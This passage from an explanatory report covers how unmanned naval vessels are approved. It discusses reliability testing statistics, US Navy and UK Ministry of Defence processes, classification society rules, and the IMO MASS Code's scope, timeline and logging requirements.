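Counting deaths would be even more misleading. If the two destroyers had been unmanned, the same collisions would have killed no sailors, and the ships might have looked safe despite the danger to people on other vessels. A fairer comparison would count collisions per hour at sea in similar traffic and separately record harm to people on other vessels.

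### Who approves an unmanned vessel

The US Navy applies the ordinary safety process of MIL-STD-882E to its unmanned vessels and adds reliability tests. Burgess (2021) reported in *Rigorous Systems Engineering Vital for Ensuring USV Reliability, Admiral Says* that the Navy planned to test engines and electrical equipment on land as well as at sea, partly because Congress was worried about the machinery. The Navy was also testing the vessels' perception systems, and the admiral in charge said that a person would always be involved in firing weapons. An armed vessel also needs the Navy's weapon safety review and must comply with Directive 3000.09 if its weapons are autonomous.

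A successful reliability demonstration can be weaker evidence than it seems. If an engine runs on land for 30 days without a failure, the same calculation as for fatal collisions shows only that it fails less than once every 10 days on average. To claim with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten 30-day voyages will succeed, the Navy would need 29 such runs without a failure. Tests on land are a cheap way to find engine faults, but they cannot reproduce an encounter like the one in July 2025. The Maritime Executive reports that Congress has since provided $174 million for a centre to test autonomy.

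Under the British Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), a committee first classes each unmanned craft as a vessel or as equipment. A vessel has to follow the collision regulations. Equipment may not need registration, but its operators still have to protect other people at sea, which may mean following the same regulations near other shipping. The committee considers size, speed, payload, area of operation and what the craft looks like to other mariners. It expects more evidence for craft that operate beyond the operator's sight or with more autonomy. The British rules explicitly require the ministry to reduce risks to third parties, whereas in the American process only the vessel's users have a formal say.

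Classification societies, which write technical rules for ships and inspect them, are another source of requirements. Voutzoulidis and Tigkas note that three of them, ABS, DNV and Bureau Veritas, have introduced preliminary frameworks for autonomous ships. These cover levels of autonomy, how people and machines interact, and resistance to cyberattack. A navy can write such rules into a contract even where no law obliges it to.

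The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships where practicable. It excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. While the Code was in draft, IMO's safety committee agreed in principle to exclude government ships, according to IACS (2026), the association of classification societies.

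Approval under the Code has five steps: a preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The owner must assess the risks and agree the format of the results with the ship's flag state, the country that registers it. The Code lists the STPA handbook among suitable references. The Code also requires the assessment to cover "systemic" hazards, which include unforeseen interactions between parts, so the owner must analyse more than component failures. If an operations centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review the original assumptions.

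IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) expects a mandatory version of the Code by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032. In 2024 the British guide expected the mandatory version in 2028. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) reports that the latest date may slip too, and that IMO can adopt the mandatory version before it has finished collecting experience with the voluntary one.

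Naval programs could adopt parts of the Code now, starting with its rules on records. The Code requires a ship to log enough detail to reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions, and to keep the data for at least 30 days. Accident investigators can request these records. Such records from the July 2025 test would probably show whether the moving boat had detected the stalled one.
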